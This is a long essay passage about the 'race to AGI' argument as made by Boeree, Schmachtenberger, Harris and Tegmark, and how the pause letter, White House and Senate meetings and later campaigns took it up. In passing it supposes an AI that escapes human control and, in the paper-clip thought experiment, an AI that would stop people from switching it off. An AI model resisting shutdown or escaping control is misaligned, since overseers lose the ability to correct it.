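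Boeree sees the same pressure among AI companies. She told Greenberg that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was once "a one horse race" with only Google DeepMind in it. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and each new entrant pushed the others to spend more on progress and less on safety. In May 2023, Harris and Boeree discussed the same incentives at Summit at Sea and linked the race to AGI with climate change, polarization and nuclear proliferation.

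In the Hear This Idea interview, Boeree also said AI could speed up bad competition elsewhere. She argued that because intelligence helps with almost any goal, AI will also help industries whose profits conflict with the public good. She mentioned alcohol marketing and, as an extreme case, methamphetamine dealers. Harris similarly remarked that AI strengthens every other arms race.

Her host asked why, if companies are badly aligned profit-seekers, none of them has ruined the world already. Boeree gave some of the credit to regulation and legal liability, but suspected that the damage was still to come, since companies are using up oil and rare materials too cheaply. The host suggested that companies are also held back because they learn slowly from crude signals such as quarterly profits and become less efficient as they add people. Boeree agreed, but expected that groups of AI agents would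 not have this weakness. If her guess is right, the fact that companies haven't ruined the world gives little reassurance about AI.

### The TED talk

Boeree gave her best-known version of the argument at TED's AI conference in October 2023, where Topol met her. TED posted the video, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (2023), on 9 November and released the 12-minute audio version on TED Talks Daily on 8 December.

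According to Video Highlight's outline of the talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, Boeree began with healthy contests, such as carmakers competing to build safer cars, then discussed filters, news and pollution before presenting AI as the latest case. Labs compete for computing power, funding and talented staff, and the pressure to move fast leads them to sacrifice safety testing. A chief executive may believe that their own team could build powerful AI safely but fear that a less careful team will release its system first. Investors who want quick returns add to the pressure.

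She also attacked the attitude of some leaders. In the talk she quoted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, without naming him, as saying he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Boeree told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she needed a "cutthroat" attitude to win at poker. She thinks that attitude is fine in a game with clear boundaries that everyone has chosen to join, but most of the people AGI would affect have not chosen to play.

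Boeree based the hopeful part of the talk on past agreements, citing the repair of the ozone layer and the reduction in nuclear weapons. She explained in interviews that the Montreal Protocol banned CFCs, the cheap refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and that the number of nuclear weapons had fallen from about 60,000 to about 13,000. She also cited the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve countries reserved the continent for peaceful scientific work.

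These cases show that countries can escape a trap, but each was easier than restraint in AI would be. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and kept selling refrigerators. By Boeree's estimate, the nuclear stockpile at its peak was ten times what it would take to destroy the world, so the superpowers could scrap most of it and still deter each other. Antarctica was too cold and remote for anyone to lose much by leaving it alone. An AI lab that holds back gives up what it most wants and has no substitute to sell.

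All three were also agreements between governments, whereas in the talk Boeree placed most of her hope in company leaders. She said that smart regulation might help but that the players themselves had the most influence. She wanted leaders who would risk their own success for the common good, and companies that would compete to have the best security and do the most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want. She credited some labs with a start. Anthropic had published a scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI had promised a fifth of its resources to alignment. Topol said that these were still only words.

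### What a filter and a frontier lab have in common

Boeree often describes a concert at which a few people near the front stand up for a better view. The people behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Influencers and AI labs resemble the concertgoers in that each gains by getting ahead of the others and has to respond to what the others do or might be doing. They give up things that many of them say they value, such as an honest photograph or another month of safety tests.

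Boeree told Greenberg that coordination gets harder as more people are involved. Labs should therefore find it easier than filter users, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while millions of people use filters and most of them will never meet. By the doping calculation, a lab with five rivals also has less reason to assume that someone is cheating than a runner with thirty does, provided the lab trusts each rival as much as the runner does.

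If a few influencers broke a pact against filters, the rest would lose some followers, whereas a single lab that broke a pact against building something dangerous could harm people everywhere, if the danger is as great as Boeree fears. An agreement among labs would need few signatures, but it would therefore need very strict checking, which would be difficult because much of a lab's work happens in private.

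The prizes differ as well. When everyone uses a filter, the contest produces nothing of value. AI labs make products people want even when they all compete, so their race is less wasteful than the filter example implies. It is also harder to give up, because a lab can hope that if it gets far enough ahead, it might stay there.

Instagram could end the filter contest by removing filters from its app, although it might lose users to a rival that kept them. Only governments have comparable power over AI companies, and each has it only within its own borders.

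Boeree made a point of refusing filters and gained followers by it. She concluded that some traps are harder to escape than others. An influencer can refuse to take part, but a Cold War government facing a hundred enemy missiles had little choice but to build more. In the algebra above, refusing brought her a reward greater than *b* − *c*, perhaps because it was unusual. Her advice that companies compete on safety assumes that a careful lab can earn a similar reward from customers, staff or investors. If it can't, its position is closer to that of the Cold War government.

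### Whether willing leaders are enough

Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, and asked for feedback. One commenter, who works on AI alignment and game theory, praised almost all of it but called the part about leaders speculative. Boeree had suggested that the key was leaders' willingness to stop playing the game. The commenter thought this might not help at all, because leaders might "just get fired if they tried". On this view, it matters more how much room leaders have to hold back and what they would lose by doing so. The task is then to make it possible for companies to compete on safety, because telling them that they should is not enough.

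The objection is sound for a leader who acts alone. As in the two-lab example, a lab that is careful while its rival rushes does worse than if it had rushed too. Its board therefore has a strong reason to replace the chief executive, and even if the board is patient, the company may still suffer in the market.

Boeree largely conceded the point in her interview with Topol, which he published in January 2024. Even if the leaders were "perfectly enlightened", she said, they would still be trapped, so both their mindset and the game itself have to change. She had told Greenberg much the same in an interview released a week before the TED video. She said that people can redesign the rules, or everyone in the game can see where it leads and accept a small personal loss. She thought that big traps usually need both, with enforcement to ensure that selfless choices benefit the people who make them.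 On the podcast Hear This Idea, she described regulation as the best tool so far for restraining misaligned industries, such as casinos and polluters.

This answer is better than the one in the talk, and it gives willing leaders something useful to do. A chief executive who would be fired for slowing down unilaterally can still support a rule that binds every competitor. Like the fine in the two-lab example, such a rule could leave every lab better off. Shareholders could gain too, so leaders are far less likely to be fired for supporting it.

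Voluntary promises have a poor record in AI. In *The Scouts* (2025), a podcast episode by Mills, Warner and colleagues, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark read out a principle called "race avoidance", which asked teams developing AI to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. The signatories included Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. Tegmark said that competition had since eroded such ideals. He campaigns on the issue, so he is not a neutral judge, but Altman's and Amodei's companies are now among the leaders in the race to develop AI.

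In an interview for the same episode, Boeree said she was extremely concerned that the world was on a "lose-lose path". She still believed a narrow path to a good outcome existed, and said finding it was a job for everyone, including people who only watch others build AI. This appeal is wider than the TED talk's call to company leaders because it includes voters, who can demand rules that no chief executive could impose alone.

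## The long interviews that tied AI to every other danger

In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Schmachtenberger tried in two long conversations to explain what AI has to do with climate change, bioweapons and the economy. A 12-minute TED talk or an hour of slides leaves little time for that.

Boeree published the first interview, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism*, on 30 March 2023 as the opening episode of her podcast, Win-Win with Liv Boeree. It lasts about an hour and a half, and a stored copy of its YouTube page shows 265,987 views, about 8 percent of the count for the "AI Dilemma" talk.

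The second, The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, came out on 17 May 2023 and lasts more than three hours. Its host, Nate Hagens, thinks that people organize themselves around profit on such a scale that the world economy behaves like a "superorganism", with a growing appetite for energy and materials that nobody controls. He and Schmachtenberger had already recorded five conversations linking his idea to the metacrisis, and in this one they added AI.

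### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Most goals are narrow, meaning they benefit some people, for a limited time, by a few measures. He imagined an agency whose budget depends on how many hungry people it feeds. Fertilizers and pesticides raise that number, but they can also damage soil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the ocean. This can happen without anyone at the agency being greedy, because an official who protected the soil and fed fewer people would lose funding.

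He told Hagens that this narrow pursuit of goals was "the underlying generative dynamic" of the metacrisis and that economic growth was a by-product. His list of generator functions, which had two or three entries in earlier interviews, now had one. The change makes it easier to see where AI fits in, since AI is intelligence in his sense turned into a tool. His argument has four steps:

1. People, companies and governments pursue narrow goals, and some of the harm falls on others.
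2. A more powerful tool lets them pursue those goals faster, so it increases the harm as well.
3. AI improves almost every other tool.
4. Unless goals or rules change, AI will therefore speed up almost every harm already under way.

Schmachtenberger supported the third step by comparing computing with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does not make its owner better at bioengineering or building drones, but computing helps with both, and with propaganda, finance and designing the chips that run better AI. Military planners call a technology "dual use" if it has both civilian and military applications, and he called AI "omni use". Software that finds new drugs can also find chemical weapons, and software that makes supply chains efficient can help someone break them. A developer who builds such software for a good purpose also makes the harmful uses easier for everyone else.

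He therefore described AI, as people now use it, as "an accelerant to all" the other risks, such as pandemics and pollution, rather than as one more of them. The exception was an AI that escapes human control and pursues its own goals, which he counted as a separate risk.

### When efficiency uses more

Schmachtenberger's clearest example was mining. Companies leave some deposits alone because the ore would cost slightly more to dig up than it would sell for. If AI makes extraction cheaper, those deposits become profitable. Each tonne might take less energy to extract, but companies dig up more ore and cause more pollution overall.

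Hagens described the general pattern, the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines did not reduce the use of coal. Whether it occurs depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k*, each unit of a service takes 1/*k* as much energy. If energy is the service's only cost, its price also falls to 1/*k* of what it was, and buyers purchase *k*^*e* times as much. Total energy use is then multiplied by *k*^(*e* − 1), so it rises only if *e* is greater than 1. When efficiency doubles, energy use rises by 41 percent if *e* is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent if *e* is 0.5.

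Whether efficiency backfires therefore depends on the product. Few people buy a second refrigerator because the first costs less to run, but a mining company has a strong reason to mine a deposit once it becomes profitable.

Hagens's statistics do not show how common the bad cases are. He said that energy efficiency had improved by 36 percent since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63 percent. But the world's population grew by about half over the same period, which alone would account for most of the increase. To show that efficiency was to blame, he would need evidence that people would have used less energy without it. He also thought that efficiency would become useful once the economy stopped growing, so he objected more to the goal of growth than to the technology.

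### Would AI speed up the remedies too?

Schmachtenberger acknowledged that AI could help cure cancers, improve batteries and breed crops that store more carbon. He said that if his own daughter were dying of cancer, he would not want to hear about slowing AI down. But if AI speeds up remedies as well as harms, he needs a reason to expect the harms to grow faster to support the fourth step of his argument.

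He offered two. The first was that it is easier to work out how to reach a goal than what else the action will affect. The second, which he had also made to Fridman, was that people who ignore risks get to market first, while those who study the dangers "run tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to". Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense while the people who made the decision keep their gains.

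These reasons are convincing for harms like carbon emissions, which are spread over billions of people and cost the polluter little. They are weaker where the likely victims can pay for protection. Banks have money to defend their computers, and governments want vaccines, so AI will improve those defences too. Whether attackers or defenders gain more has to be worked out separately for each danger. Schmachtenberger is probably right that AI accelerates every risk, but that doesn't mean every risk will get worse.

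### The market as a misaligned superintelligence

The other main claim in these interviews starts from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into them, including people, because its goal leaves out everything else people value. Schmachtenberger told Boeree that the economy already behaves like this, with capital as the paper clips, according to *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, a set of time-stamped notes. He added that the thought experiment helps people understand Moloch, and that Moloch helps them see that this kind of risk already exists without any runaway AI.

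He went through the reasoning more slowly with Hagens, beginning with Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that many separate decisions to buy and sell produce an overall result that nobody chose. The result would be good if people only wanted things that improved their lives and prices covered every cost. In practice, companies create demand for things that do not help their customers and leave other people to pay for the damage.

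The comparison with AI follows from his definition of intelligence. A chess program achieves one kind of goal, but the economy achieves goals in every field, so he considers it general. Nobody directs it, so it is autonomous, and it can do far more than any individual. He said it runs on human minds much as an AI runs on chips. He considers it misaligned because it serves "the collection of all the narrow goals" at the expense of everything else.

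He concluded from this that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI under capitalism and national rivalry, because a group with narrow goals will build an AI that serves those goals. He thought only a group devoted to "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" might avoid this.

### Is it an argument or an analogy?

Much of Schmachtenberger's argument about the market is analogy, and he is inconsistent about what the market optimizes. He said it was capital in his conversation with Boeree, but everyone's narrow goals taken together in his conversation with Hagens. A system that maximized capital would reinvest everything it made, but households consume more than half of the world's output. And people's narrow goals include feeding their children, which is hardly a misaligned aim. Economists have a simpler description, in which a market responds to what people want in proportion to what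 they can pay and neglects whatever nobody pays for. This explains pollution without assuming that the economy has a hidden purpose.

*Alignment at Large*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, adopts Schmachtenberger's argument and credits it to the Boeree conversation. But it calls the economic system "aligned-ish" because living standards and life expectancy have risen greatly over two centuries. The paper-clip machine would not have produced those gains. Schmachtenberger also told Hagens that communist and feudal societies caused many of the same harms, which fits his theory about narrow goals but weakens the case against markets in particular.

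The analogy is also poor on the question of who can correct the system. The AI in the thought experiment is frightening partly because it would understand that people wanted to switch it off and would stop them, whereas a market can't plan to resist. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, but their competitors may support the same rules, and most people in a market can also vote. Schmachtenberger himself said that a government can keep loggers out of a national forest. The world economy is hard to correct because rival governments disagree and no authority stands above them.

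The two also learn differently. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to bring its output closer to a measurable target, and they can then copy the result exactly. An economy learns when firms fail and investors move their money, which can take years, and nobody can copy a good company exactly. The show notes for Boeree's interview on Hear This Idea quote the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says that corporations are "much stupider than the sum of their parts". Gwern argues that because corporations can't reproduce reliably, the best one never takes over the business world the way a fitter virus displaces weaker variants. The notes also cite a study of more than 23,000 listed companies by the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West as a source for her host's point that companies lose efficiency as they grow.

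This evidence is about firms, so Schmachtenberger could reply that markets combine knowledge no single firm has. But the differences in speed and copying remain, and if anything they make AI look more dangerous than the economy. People have had centuries to learn to regulate trade, but would have much less time with a system that improved every few months.

### What an AI inherits from its makers

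Hagens pointed out that profit is the goal of the people who control an AI, not of the AI itself. Schmachtenberger agreed that an AI's goal is whatever its developers give it, but said they choose that goal to serve their organization.

A company that wants profit might train its chatbot to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests because customers and regulators expect it, and the chatbot itself need not have profit as a goal. The company's aims still affect which products it builds, how long it tests them and whom it sells them to.

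Schmachtenberger argues that even if researchers could make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, pollution would remain a problem, because an obedient AI would help a polluting company pollute more cheaply. This conclusion follows from ordinary incentives and weak regulation, whether or not anyone thinks of the market as intelligent. It also suggests an ordinary remedy, which is to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

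His own condition for safe development is much less useful. He said that no list of measures could capture the thriving of all life, because any list would leave out something that matters. If so, no group could show that it had the right goal, and a government could not tell a responsible developer from a reckless one.

### Wisdom, ploughs and the Sabbath

Schmachtenberger calls the missing element wisdom, by which he means paying attention to the whole and being willing to hold back. He used the invention of the plough to illustrate its weakness. People who believed in the spirit of the buffalo might refuse to castrate and whip an animal to make it pull a plough. Neighbours without these scruples grew more food, had more children and survived bad seasons better. The plough then became "obligate", because any group that refused it fell behind those that used it.

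Hagens kept asking whether wiser groups must always lose. Schmachtenberger answered that they can win if a rule binds everyone, and gave the Sabbath as an example. If some people work seven days a week, the rest have to do the same or fall behind. A compulsory day of rest removes that advantage and gives everyone time to think about which goals are worth having. Hagens suggested that AI needed an equivalent. The example is a good one because the rule can work without everyone being wise, but someone has to enforce it, which is again the difficulty between rival countries.

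A group with good values could also try copying whatever strategy works for its rivals, then use its gains well. AI safety researchers call the belief that this will work the "strategy-stealing assumption". Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, later examined how it might fail. He argues that even if people learn to control advanced AI, values such as beauty or preventing suffering could lose to "locust-like" values of growth and power for their own sake. His worry is close to Schmachtenberger's, but he is more specific about what would have to go wrong.

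Schmachtenberger rejected both refusing the technology and trying to win the AI race for good ends. He thought that people who refuse it give up their influence over the future, and he regarded the plan to win first and behave well afterward as motivated reasoning. His examples were OpenAI, which was founded out of concern for safety but was by then racing its competitors, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and ended up in the same position. The remaining option was an agreement to slow down, and he admitted that the prospects for one did not look good.

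He did give AI a place in the third attractor. One central AI could in theory track all environmental harm and manage the economy, but he thought whoever controlled it would have unchecked power. He preferred using computing to help people make decisions together. A democracy designed today might, for example, let people vote from home and use cryptography to show where information came from. These tools might improve a country's politics, but they would give it little reason to trust a rival's promise to stop building AI.

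### What Tegmark and the Rogan episode kept

Lex Fridman's April 2023 interview with Max Tegmark was also long, at two hours and 48 minutes, but Tegmark had a much more specific request, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They recorded it a few hours before the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for that pause. *Max Tegmark on Existential Risk and a Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Training*, a post about the episode, says he discussed the "temptations of Moloch" facing developers of AI and social networks. The podcast's episode page, *Max Tegmark*, lists Alexander's essay among the works mentioned.

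He gave technical reasons for urgency. According to *Summary*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that training a model on something as simple as predicting the next word can give it surprisingly complex abilities. He also said existing models were so inefficient that small improvements brought large gains. He thought safety research was not keeping up, and he saw a coordinated global pause as the only chance to change that.

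Tegmark used Moloch to explain why the pause had to be coordinated. He kept this part of the fuller account but applied it to one danger and made one request. Listeners could support him without accepting any theory about capitalism or economic growth, so his proposal was much easier to campaign for than Schmachtenberger's.

Harris returned to The Joe Rogan Experience in December 2023, for episode 2076, with Raskin instead of Schmachtenberger, and the conversation was closer to the "AI Dilemma" talk. Deciphr AI's machine-written summary, *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, lists animal communication, social media's pursuit of engagement, the unexpected abilities of new models and the need for urgent global coordination. Harris and Raskin still discussed the AI race and called for an agreement, but they mostly left out the wider theory of civilization.

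Rogan's show took the subject to people who may never have looked for a podcast about AI. EssentiallySports' *Taylor Swift Song on Napster* reported on the episode for fans of mixed martial arts and highlighted Harris's explanation of how GPT-4 works, in which he used Swift as an example.

### What three hours allowed and what they cost

The long format gave Hagens time to ask what words meant, repeat objections and get fuller answers. It also seems to have changed his mind. At the end he apologized to Schmachtenberger, saying that since they met four years earlier he had considered the limits to growth a greater risk than AI, and had not understood until that day how the two were connected. Hagens was already a friend and accepted most of the framework, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptic would respond, but it does show that the accelerant argument could persuade someone who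 cared about ecology that AI mattered to it.

Other listeners had to wait longer to hear about AI. The Great Simplification's transcript is 83 pages long. After 41 minutes Hagens asked what the odds were that they would never get to AI, and after an hour and a half he asked whether they were ready to talk about it. Boeree's episode has a similar order, with the chapter list in Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* putting the metacrisis and capitalism first and reaching AI development after 58 minutes.

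Mistakes also went uncorrected. Schmachtenberger, who told Hagens that he was not an AI expert, said that GPT-3 had gained 100 million users in about six weeks, when he meant ChatGPT. He called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a large investor but did not own it. He also said that a chess program had played itself a trillion times in three hours, but the program, AlphaZero, played about 44 million games in nine hours. These errors don't undermine his argument, but listeners had no easy way to know which details to trust.

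The loose format was a bigger problem for his main claims. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that the world's markets and states already formed a superintelligence. A few minutes later he said that they had not finished answering whether the market was one and would not get to it that day. In an essay, he would have had to settle the question before drawing conclusions from it.

Harris was still using long interviews in November 2025, when he warned about the race to AGI on The Diary of a CEO. According to the introduction to The Singju Post's transcript, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), a tiny group of chief executives is driving the race and privately accepts a serious risk of extinction. That account puts much more of the responsibility on individuals than Schmachtenberger did.

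## What news coverage, officials and later campaigns kept of the account

The idea of a race that no company can quit on its own spread much further than the theory around it. The table follows six parts of the account through three sets of documents: *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months; the public record of the White House and Senate meetings on AI in 2023, two of which Harris attended; and the Center for Humane Technology's campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

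| Part of the account | Pause letter, March 2023 | Official record, 2023 | The Center's work, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race no one can leave | Central | Mostly a contest with China that the United States should win | Central |
| Exponential technology | In part: ever more powerful systems with unpredictable abilities | In part: Biden expected faster change than in the past 50 years | Yes: AI speeds up every other field |
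| Consumption of the substrate | No | No sign of it | Rarely, mainly when Harris talks to Hagens |
| Shared causes of many crises | No | No sign of it | In part: Harris blames incentives for the harms of both social media and AI |
| Two bad futures | No | No sign of them | Yes, as "chaos" and "dystopia" |
| Redesign of institutions | New regulators, audits and liability | Voluntary commitments, and disagreement about a new agency | New laws, social norms and product designs |
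| The word "metacrisis" | Absent | Absent from Biden's published remarks | Absent from Harris's 2025 TED talk |

The absence of the word "metacrisis" proves little, because Harris and Raskin had already dropped most of the vocabulary from their own talk. It is harder to tell whether the parts of the account that do appear came from Schmachtenberger or from somewhere else.

### Where the "out-of-control race" came from

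The letter is dated 22 March 2023, the day Harris and Raskin appeared on NBC. It described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. It called for a pause that was public, verifiable and joined by "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly.

These conditions make sense if the labs are in a trap, and the Future of Life Institute described one in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute believed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

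According to the same answers, the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The institute did not name the nonprofits. Harris ran one that had just turned to AI, so the institute could have consulted him, but there is no evidence that it did.

The letter's reference list cites AI safety research, including work by Russell, Tegmark, Carlsmith and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed races between AI developers. It includes no metacrisis writer. The opening paragraph also cites the Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute drew up with researchers in 2017. They include "race avoidance", which Tegmark later read out on *The Scouts*. The institute had therefore been warning about an AI race for six years and did not need to learn the idea from Schmachtenberger.

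The two groups had some links. Boeree had discussed Moloch on the institute's podcast six days before the date on the letter, and Tegmark used Moloch to explain why a pause had to be coordinated. Wozniak introduced the "AI Dilemma" talk and then signed the letter. But the name Moloch traces back to Scott Alexander, who wrote for people already worried about AI. The phrase "out of control" may have been common inside the industry, because if Harris remembers his January phone call correctly, his caller also used it to describe the arms race.

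In 2023, and again in 2025, some admirers of Schmachtenberger complained online that people working on AI safety had barely discussed the metacrisis. They saw a large overlap between the two groups, especially in their attention to failures of coordination, but AI researchers had reached that subject independently. People who had hardly heard of Schmachtenberger are unlikely to have learned about races from him, though the complaints don't settle the matter, because an idea can spread without its author's name. The simplest explanation is that both groups took the idea of the trap from game theory, and that Alexander's essay gave many of them a shared way to talk about it.

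News organizations immediately repeated the letter's phrase "out-of-control race." Wired put it under the headline *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, and the IET, a British engineering institution, used it in a headline. A headline can convey alarm without explaining the reason for it. The phrase could describe a race caused by reckless companies, in which case one sensible company could simply stop.

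Six months later, when the labs had not paused, Tegmark told The Guardian that many company leaders had privately wanted to pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He added that no company could pause alone. Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned on AI for years, was describing the multipolar trap in a national newspaper. His account relies on private conversations, however, and an executive risks nothing by telling a campaigner that he would love to stop.

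The Future of Life Institute claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The Center credits its own talk with bringing "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. Each is judging its own work, and the effects of the letter and the talk are very hard to separate because both reached the public within about two weeks of each other, just after GPT-4 came out.

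### Harris at the White House meeting

Harris met Biden on 20 June 2023 at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. The White House press pool (2023) passed on an attendance list that also includes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology. Reporters were in the room for about four minutes. They shouted questions about the guilty plea of the president's son Hunter and asked none about AI.

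Biden (2023) said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* that social media had already shown the harm that powerful technology can do "without the right safeguards in place". This resembles Harris's argument about a first contact with AI, but Biden used the point to support a privacy law that he had requested in his State of the Union address in February, a month before the San Francisco talk. He did not mention a race between companies, and he treated disinformation, bias and privacy as separate problems to manage.

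Harris described the closed part to NPR two days later, in an interview published by KALW as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). He said the guests had discussed discrimination, mistaken face recognition, and public funding for AI that might help with cancer and climate change. He had focused on "truth, trust and democracy", giving as examples a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. By his own account, Harris spoke to the president mainly about disinformation, which he had called a symptom in his March talk.

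Harris waited until his NPR interview to discuss the AI race. He said talk about ethics "will get bulldozed by the incentives" to release AI as fast as possible, and suggested making companies liable for the harm their models cause. He also repeated his comparison with nuclear weapons. When the interviewer asked whether the meeting had produced any specific proposals, he said it had not dealt with them, but that he was discussing some with other officials.

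The timing makes it hard to credit the talk with what the White House did next. On the day of the meeting, Fortune (2023) reported that the president's chief of staff was already preparing actions for the coming weeks, that senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, and that the administration wanted commitments from companies. The White House's *ICYMI* (2023), a summary published the next day, listed earlier steps, including the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" from October 2022.

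Harris may have had more influence in private. Bruce Reed, who led the work on Biden's executive order on AI, had hosted him at the White House that spring, but no provision of the order is known to have come from Harris. Even a provision on liability, his favourite remedy, would be weak evidence of his influence, because liability was also among the pause letter's recommendations.

### The Senate turns the race towards China

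On 13 September 2023, Harris attended the first of nine closed AI Insight Forums organized by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted more than 65 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions, and 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. When Schumer asked whether the government should play a part in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to use existing ones. Nobody proposed or promised any commitments.

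Outside the room, Harris emphasized the race between AI companies. In Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he said that once one company releases a new capability, the others have to follow, and that the raised hands mattered because only government could restrain them all. He was pleased that Musk had praised the agencies that regulate aircraft and drugs. He also warned that the answer was "not going to be as simple as passing a law", which made his request harder for senators to act on.

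The raised hands are weaker evidence of agreement than Harris suggested, because a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose every bill that would slow it down. In the two-lab example, a lab should welcome a rule that makes both labs careful but resist one that binds it alone or that it expects its rival to evade.

The day before the forum, the administration had announced that eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, had joined the seven that made voluntary safety commitments in July. They promised, among other things, to test systems thoroughly before release. Harris and Raskin had asked for something close to this in March, but the commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

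AI safety writers had more visible success in the Senate than metacrisis writers did. Tegmark spoke at the second AI Insight Forum, and *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) contains five policy recommendations. Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving 17 guests 30 seconds each to state their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Russell, who was there, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

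Competition came up often at these meetings, but rarely as the source of the danger. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) to the eighth forum, Schumer suggested that competition among open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use, could help make AI safer. At the ninth forum, on national security, he mentioned China eight times in about 450 words, and most of the technology companies asked for more government money to speed up military AI. These senators and executives accepted that there was a race but concluded that the United States should develop AI faster. Describing AI development as a race is compatible with that conclusion, even though Harris wanted the opposite.

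### Senator Murphy's two races

By 2025 this second meaning had become an argument against regulation. In an essay that June, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called it a "fraud" to claim that regulating AI would mean losing to China, at a time when his view was becoming less popular in Washington (Axios, 2025).

A press release from Sen. Chris Murphy's office quotes his essay at length. Murphy wrote that companies such as Google and OpenAI were rushing to release AGI "in order to beat each other to the market", and that every executive he met had admitted to building a machine they could not understand or control. On China, he argued, as Harris and Raskin had in 2023, that careless use of AI could ruin America from within and that the Chinese government was itself being cautious. He pointed to China's early AI regulations and to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, as evidence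 that a country can regulate AI and still make progress.

Murphy had probably come across the talk, since he repeated one of its technical claims in a March 2023 tweet. But both answers were common by 2025, and he said he learned about the race from his meetings with executives.

Murphy also changed the explanation for the companies' behavior. Harris usually describes people who would like to be careful but can't be because of competition. Murphy wrote that profit was the only value guiding the industry and dismissed its talk of ethics as "whitewash". If Harris is right, some company leaders should support a strict rule that binds everyone, whereas Murphy's explanation suggests that Congress should expect them to fight it. Murphy's version is easier to turn into a campaign because voters can blame the companies.

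He did not want to end every race. "I want to beat China in the race for advanced AI," he wrote, but "not at any cost". Harris and Raskin had drawn the same distinction in 2023, when they asked companies to slow their releases while American research continued at full speed.

Murphy's main concern was jobs, a subject Harris had told his 2023 audience his talk was not about. According to Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, Murphy thought the threat to jobs would be "good politics" for whichever party took it more seriously. Harris has since focused more on jobs too. In his March 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he spent several minutes on what would happen if businesses paid a few AI companies instead of workers.

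### Chaos, dystopia and the narrow path

The two bad futures, missing from the documents of 2023, came back in a talk Harris gave at TED in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. Harris (2025), in *The Narrow Path*, asked how society should distribute the power that AI brings and described two directions:

- "Let It Rip" means giving AI to everyone, with open models and few rules. Businesses, scientists and poorer countries all benefit, but so do fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons. The probable result is chaos.
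- "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few trusted companies or to the state. That makes misuse easier to prevent but gives those few enormous wealth and power, including the means to watch everyone. The probable result is dystopia.

Harris wanted a narrow path between them, on which "power is matched with responsibility at every level".

The TED talk's "narrow path" is very close to Schmachtenberger's third attractor, which the Center for Humane Technology had summarized in 2021, but the name has a different source. In *The Narrow Path*, the Center's podcast episode with the economist Sam Hammond, Raskin said the TED talk had borrowed from a talk of Hammond's. Hammond traced the idea to *The Narrow Corridor*, a book co-written by the economist Daron Acemoglu about how free countries balance the power of the state and the power of society. Raskin thought Hammond had also borrowed from the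 "AI Dilemma".

Most likely, Harris had known the pair of bad futures for years and found a better name and clearer examples for them in Hammond's work. Other details of the TED talk point to Schmachtenberger. Harris called AI "omni-use", an unusual word that Schmachtenberger had used with Hagens two years earlier. He argued that progress in biotechnology does not help anyone build rockets, while progress in AI helps with both, adapting Schmachtenberger's comparison with nuclear weapons. He ended by defining wisdom as restraint. In his written thanks for help with the talk, Harris named Boeree but not Schmachtenberger.

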